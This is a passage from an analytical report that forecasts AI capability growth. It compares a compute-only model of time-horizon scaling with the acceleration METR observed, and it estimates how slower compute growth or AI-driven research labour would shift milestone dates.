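They tested one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same methods. Over four orders of magnitude of training compute, a single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation in the time horizon within each family and benchmark. After adjusting for how efficiently the models divided compute between model size and the amount of training text, it explained 95 percent. The slope flattened somewhat for the largest models, and two families are a small sample. The test also didn't measure how experiments improve methods, which is the more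 doubtful part of the theory.

Whitfill and colleagues based the forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply a slowdown from about 2028. They compared it with a continuation of past growth.

| Task length and success rate | Delay caused by slower compute growth |
|---|---|
| One week, 50% | 2 years |
| One month, 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month, 80% | 7 years |

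Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. When the team let the slope keep flattening as it had in the largest open models, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

The slowdown hasn't begun, so results from 2026 can't confirm or refute these dates. They can be used to check whether progress moves in proportion to compute, and so far it hasn't. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, but by early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, nearly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's R&D compute had grown at almost the same rate as the time horizon, so under the model its growth should also have risen to about tenfold a year. OpenAI's total compute grew only 3.2- to 4.5-fold in 2025, and its R&D compute grew more slowly.

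*METR Time Horizons* concluded that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed, because companies can find methods, such as reinforcement learning, that achieve a lot with a small part of it. The slowdown it predicted for 2026 or 2027 hasn't appeared in the scores from November 2026. But the time horizon is now hard to use as a check, because the benchmark's longest task took about 30 hours and Todd's estimate for Mythos was already around 40.

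METR's finding at Anthropic is a harder test for the compute-only model. Suppose that training and experimental compute had both been growing fourfold a year, that λ/β is about 1, and that index scores rise in step with the logarithm of the time horizon. If training compute kept growing fourfold, experimental compute would have had to grow much faster to explain the acceleration:

| Acceleration to explain | Required growth in experimental compute |
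|---|---|
| 1.1× (lowest analysis) | 5-fold a year |
| 1.4× (all developers) | 12-fold a year |
| 1.9× (main estimate) | 50-fold a year |

Only the lowest of these looks possible for a company whose total spending grew about fourfold. Tadepalli's extra chips can therefore explain part of the acceleration, but the compute-only model can't explain all of it unless METR's estimate is far too high.

Whitfill and colleagues recognised that leaving out labour was contestable, since it assumes away any feedback loop in which AI improves AI. In an appendix they added human researchers, whose number at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slowed progress by about 45 percent instead of 50, so leaving out labour seemed to make little difference to the result.

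It matters much more if AI does the research. With the same constants and compute growing fourfold a year, raising the growth of effective labour from 1.6-fold to tenfold a year speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.5, which is within METR's range. With labour growing tenfold, halving the growth of compute slows progress by 28 percent. The tenfold figure is Cotra's rough estimate for the speed-up in labour, treated here as if it happened in one year. Progress would stay faster only if labour kept growing at that rate.
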